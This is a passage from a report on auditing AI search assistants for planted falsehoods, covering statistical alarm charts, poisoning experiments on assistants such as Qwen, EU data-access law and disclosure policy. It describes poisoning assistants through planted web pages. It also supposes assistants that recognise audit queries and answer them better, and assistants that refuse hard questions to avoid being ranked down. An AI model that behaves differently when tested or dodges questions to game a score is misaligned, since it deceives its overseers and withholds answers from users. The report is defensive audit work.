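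The second stage also has a statistical advantage because it tests fewer questions. A complete split between two sets of eight runs gives a p-value of 0.00016. With one comparison per question, a full round of 500 questions could not flag that split, because Holm's correction would require a p-value of 0.0001 or less. With 75 questions the limit rises to 0.00067, so the second stage could flag it. This holds only if the test excludes the first-stage answers, since the auditor picked most of these questions for the disagreement in those answers.

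### Detecting a change

Small increases over several rounds can reveal a problem that no single round shows. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, adds these increases together.

Suppose that 50 of the panel's questions ask for airlines' and banks' support numbers, and that on average four of them raise an alarm for harmless reasons. If x_t is the number of alarms in round t, the chart plots

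S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 4 − 1).

The 4 is the usual average number of alarms. The 1 is an allowance, set at half the increase the auditor wants to detect, here a rise from four alarms to six. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long quiet period from cancelling out a later rise. The auditor investigates when S exceeds a limit, say 8.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
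| Alarms | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The chart signals in round 9, four rounds after the rise began. No single round reached the ten alarms required by a common one-round rule (three standard deviations above the average). If each question raises false alarms independently at the usual rate, the chart will signal by mistake about once in 400 rounds. With 20 such charts, the auditor can expect a mistaken signal about every 20 rounds.

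The alarm on a single question is still needed alongside the chart. A campaign against many brands would raise the chart, but one planted number for Brindle Air would add only one alarm per round, too few to raise it reliably.

To find the cause of a rise, the auditor should keep one set of charts by topic and another by assistant. Different causes will probably produce different patterns in the charts, although no study has tested how reliably those patterns distinguish the causes.

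| Cause | Assistants | Topics | Answers with search off | Cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | One, or several that use the same model | Many | Change | May stay the same |
| Search update | One, or several that use the same index | Many | Stay the same | Change across many topics |
| Poisoned topic | A few at first, others later | One | Stay the same | One new page or copies of it |
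| Real news | Most of them | One | Stay the same | Several independent pages |

Poisoning can affect different assistants at different times. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Qwen cited the articles about the invented keyboard before they were deleted, while Doubao and Yuanbao cited them afterwards. On a chart for Qwen alone, the problem would have appeared to be over.

After a confirmed model update, the auditor has to measure the usual alarm rate again, because the old average no longer applies. The new average should exclude questions with unresolved alarms. Otherwise, alarms caused by a planted claim would count as normal from then on.

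### Existing tools and programmes

Liu and colleagues built two tools that cover parts of this work. AICiteMonitor controls a web browser to type each question into an assistant, extracts the links from the answer, and identifies the domains behind them. InfluenceTracker drafts test articles with a language model, inserts markers, publishes the articles, and searches later answers for their links and markers. It records the time of each event. An auditor could use tools like these to collect answers and test the audit, but would still need software to compare the claims.

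NewsGuard already repeats its tests on live chatbots, but its audits do not look for falsehoods nobody has identified yet. When the EBU announced its 2025 study, it called for continuous independent monitoring and said it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Journalists have to grade every answer in the study, which limits how often it can run. An auditor could compare the assistants' answers to pick out doubtful ones for journalists to grade.

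### Is automated querying allowed?

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output" and circumventing rate limits. Its *Business terms* allow customers to extract data only through the APIs. An auditor in Europe who automates ChatGPT's website therefore risks breaking the contract, while one who uses the API tests a somewhat different product. The auditor must check other companies' terms separately. Liu and colleagues queried at ordinary rates and tried to follow each platform's terms, but did not claim that anyone had formally reviewed their compliance.

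European law may override such terms for some researchers. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must give qualifying researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on their interfaces, for research into "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

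The most useful precedent is the European Commission's decision in December 2025 to fine the social network X €120 million, partly because its terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission held that a contractual ban on such collection directly contradicts Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, according to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026). Researchers need not belong to an institution, live in the EU or ask permission first, but they must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A platform may still block a researcher's software, and the researcher then has to prove eligibility.

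X has since promised to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in July and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient.

ChatGPT's search function now falls under the same law. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was a "very large online search engine" and that the additional duties would apply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. They expect Article 40(12) to cover any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

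Two questions about ChatGPT remain open. The first is whether the Act covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes the designation as covering "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The second question is whether an answer counts as publicly accessible data before anyone has asked for it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, gives social media posts and shop listings as examples, and both exist before a researcher collects them. OpenAI could argue that the X decision does not extend to answers that its model writes on request.

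Google and Bing are the other two designated search engines, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), so the group excludes Perplexity and Claude. Google filed a risk assessment for AI Overviews, which appear in its search engine, before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. In April, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode under the Act (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026).

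Article 40(4) also lets vetted researchers request internal data. An auditor could ask which pages an assistant retrieved but did not cite, which would separate search failures from model failures. They could also ask when the company was testing a new version on some of its users, which would explain some false alarms.

This route is slow. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests, about how many people still visit websites after reading AI Overviews. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but Bruns wrote in notes from a conference talk two weeks later that regulators had not approved any Article 40(4) requests. Researchers must also apply separately for each company. An audit that has to start soon should therefore not depend on internal data.

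### Who pays and who decides

Funding from AI companies would give them influence over an audit of their own products. Funding from a firm that sells visibility in AI answers would create a different conflict of interest, and the auditor could lose the protection of Article 40(12). Public broadcasters, research funders and consumer groups are safer sources. Regulators could also charge AI companies a fee and use it to fund an auditor the companies do not choose. The DSA already requires designated services to pay for independent audits, but those audits check compliance with legal duties, not the accuracy of answers.

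Two reviewers should judge each alarm independently without knowing which assistant wrote the answer, and a third should settle disagreements. They should be able to mark an alarm "unresolved", because some facts can't be established in the time available. Each verdict should name the type of failure. A company can fix an unsupported date by checking answers more strictly against their sources, but it needs better source selection to stop repeating what the travel site says.

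The auditor should send each company its findings with the stored answers and page copies, and set a deadline for a reply. Liu and colleagues reported their results to the operators of all ten assistants, and six acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it in future improvements. A reply does not show that a company has fixed anything, so the auditor should test again afterward with new wordings and similar subjects. A company can easily correct one reported question and leave the weakness in place.

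### When to publish

Publishing a finding can make the problem worse. A report that a travel site gives 18 tonnes for Ostrey Bridge is a new page containing "Ostrey Bridge" and "18 tonnes", which an assistant might retrieve. The travel site's author can also learn from the report that the page worked.

How long an auditor should wait before publishing an error depends on the harm it could cause. If an assistant gives a scammer's number for an airline, the auditor should alert the company, the airline and the website's host the same day. A public warning can follow as soon as the airline confirms its real number, without repeating the false one. For an error that is unlikely to hurt anyone soon, the auditor could allow 30 days for a correction. The published report should put the true figure first and keep the exact queries and planted pages in an archive that search engines cannot read. Other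 researchers should be able to apply for access so they can check the findings.

Liu and colleagues followed a similar policy, publishing their measurements but withholding the templates for writing the planted articles. They argued that firms already sell this service, so defenders gain more from the results than attackers do. Most of the 13 firms they surveyed advertise monitoring of AI answers, so professional attackers probably don't need an audit to know which pages succeed. Amateurs may not know, which is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack that still works.

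The auditor's own test pages need an end date too. Liu and colleagues deleted theirs within four weeks of each phase ending and then questioned the assistants again. The posts they had bought were on other people's accounts, so they could only ask for those to be deleted.

### Gaming the audit

A company might recognise the auditor's questions and give them special treatment. Volkswagen did this with emissions tests, using software in its diesel cars that detected a test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Thousands of similar questions from a few network addresses would be easy to spot, and the company could answer them using more searches or a better model.

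To test for this, the auditor can ask volunteers to put some of the same questions to the assistants from their own devices, with saved memories switched off. Suppose reviewers find errors in 5% of 400 answers to the auditor and 9% of 400 answers to volunteers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, so the auditor should investigate. Differences in location or device could also cause such a gap, so the volunteers and the auditor's software should match on both.

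The audit could also make assistants more alike. If newspapers ranked assistants by how often they contradict the others, a company could improve its ranking by using the same search index as its rivals or citing the same few popular sites. Its assistant would make fewer unusual mistakes but more of the mistakes its rivals make, which comparison misses. The company could also avoid contradictions by having its assistant refuse difficult questions.

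The auditor should therefore never publish disagreement as a score. It should rank assistants by the errors that reviewers have confirmed, including errors found in a random sample of unanimous answers, and report refusals separately. If one assistant correctly gives 7.5 tonnes while seven others give 18, it should then rank above them.

The auditor can also track convergence directly. In March 2026, the Jaccard similarity between two assistants' 20 most-cited domains averaged 0.20. If that figure rises over several years and confirmed errors do not fall, the assistants are becoming worse checks on one another, and the auditor will have to spend more of the budget on answers that the comparison did not flag.
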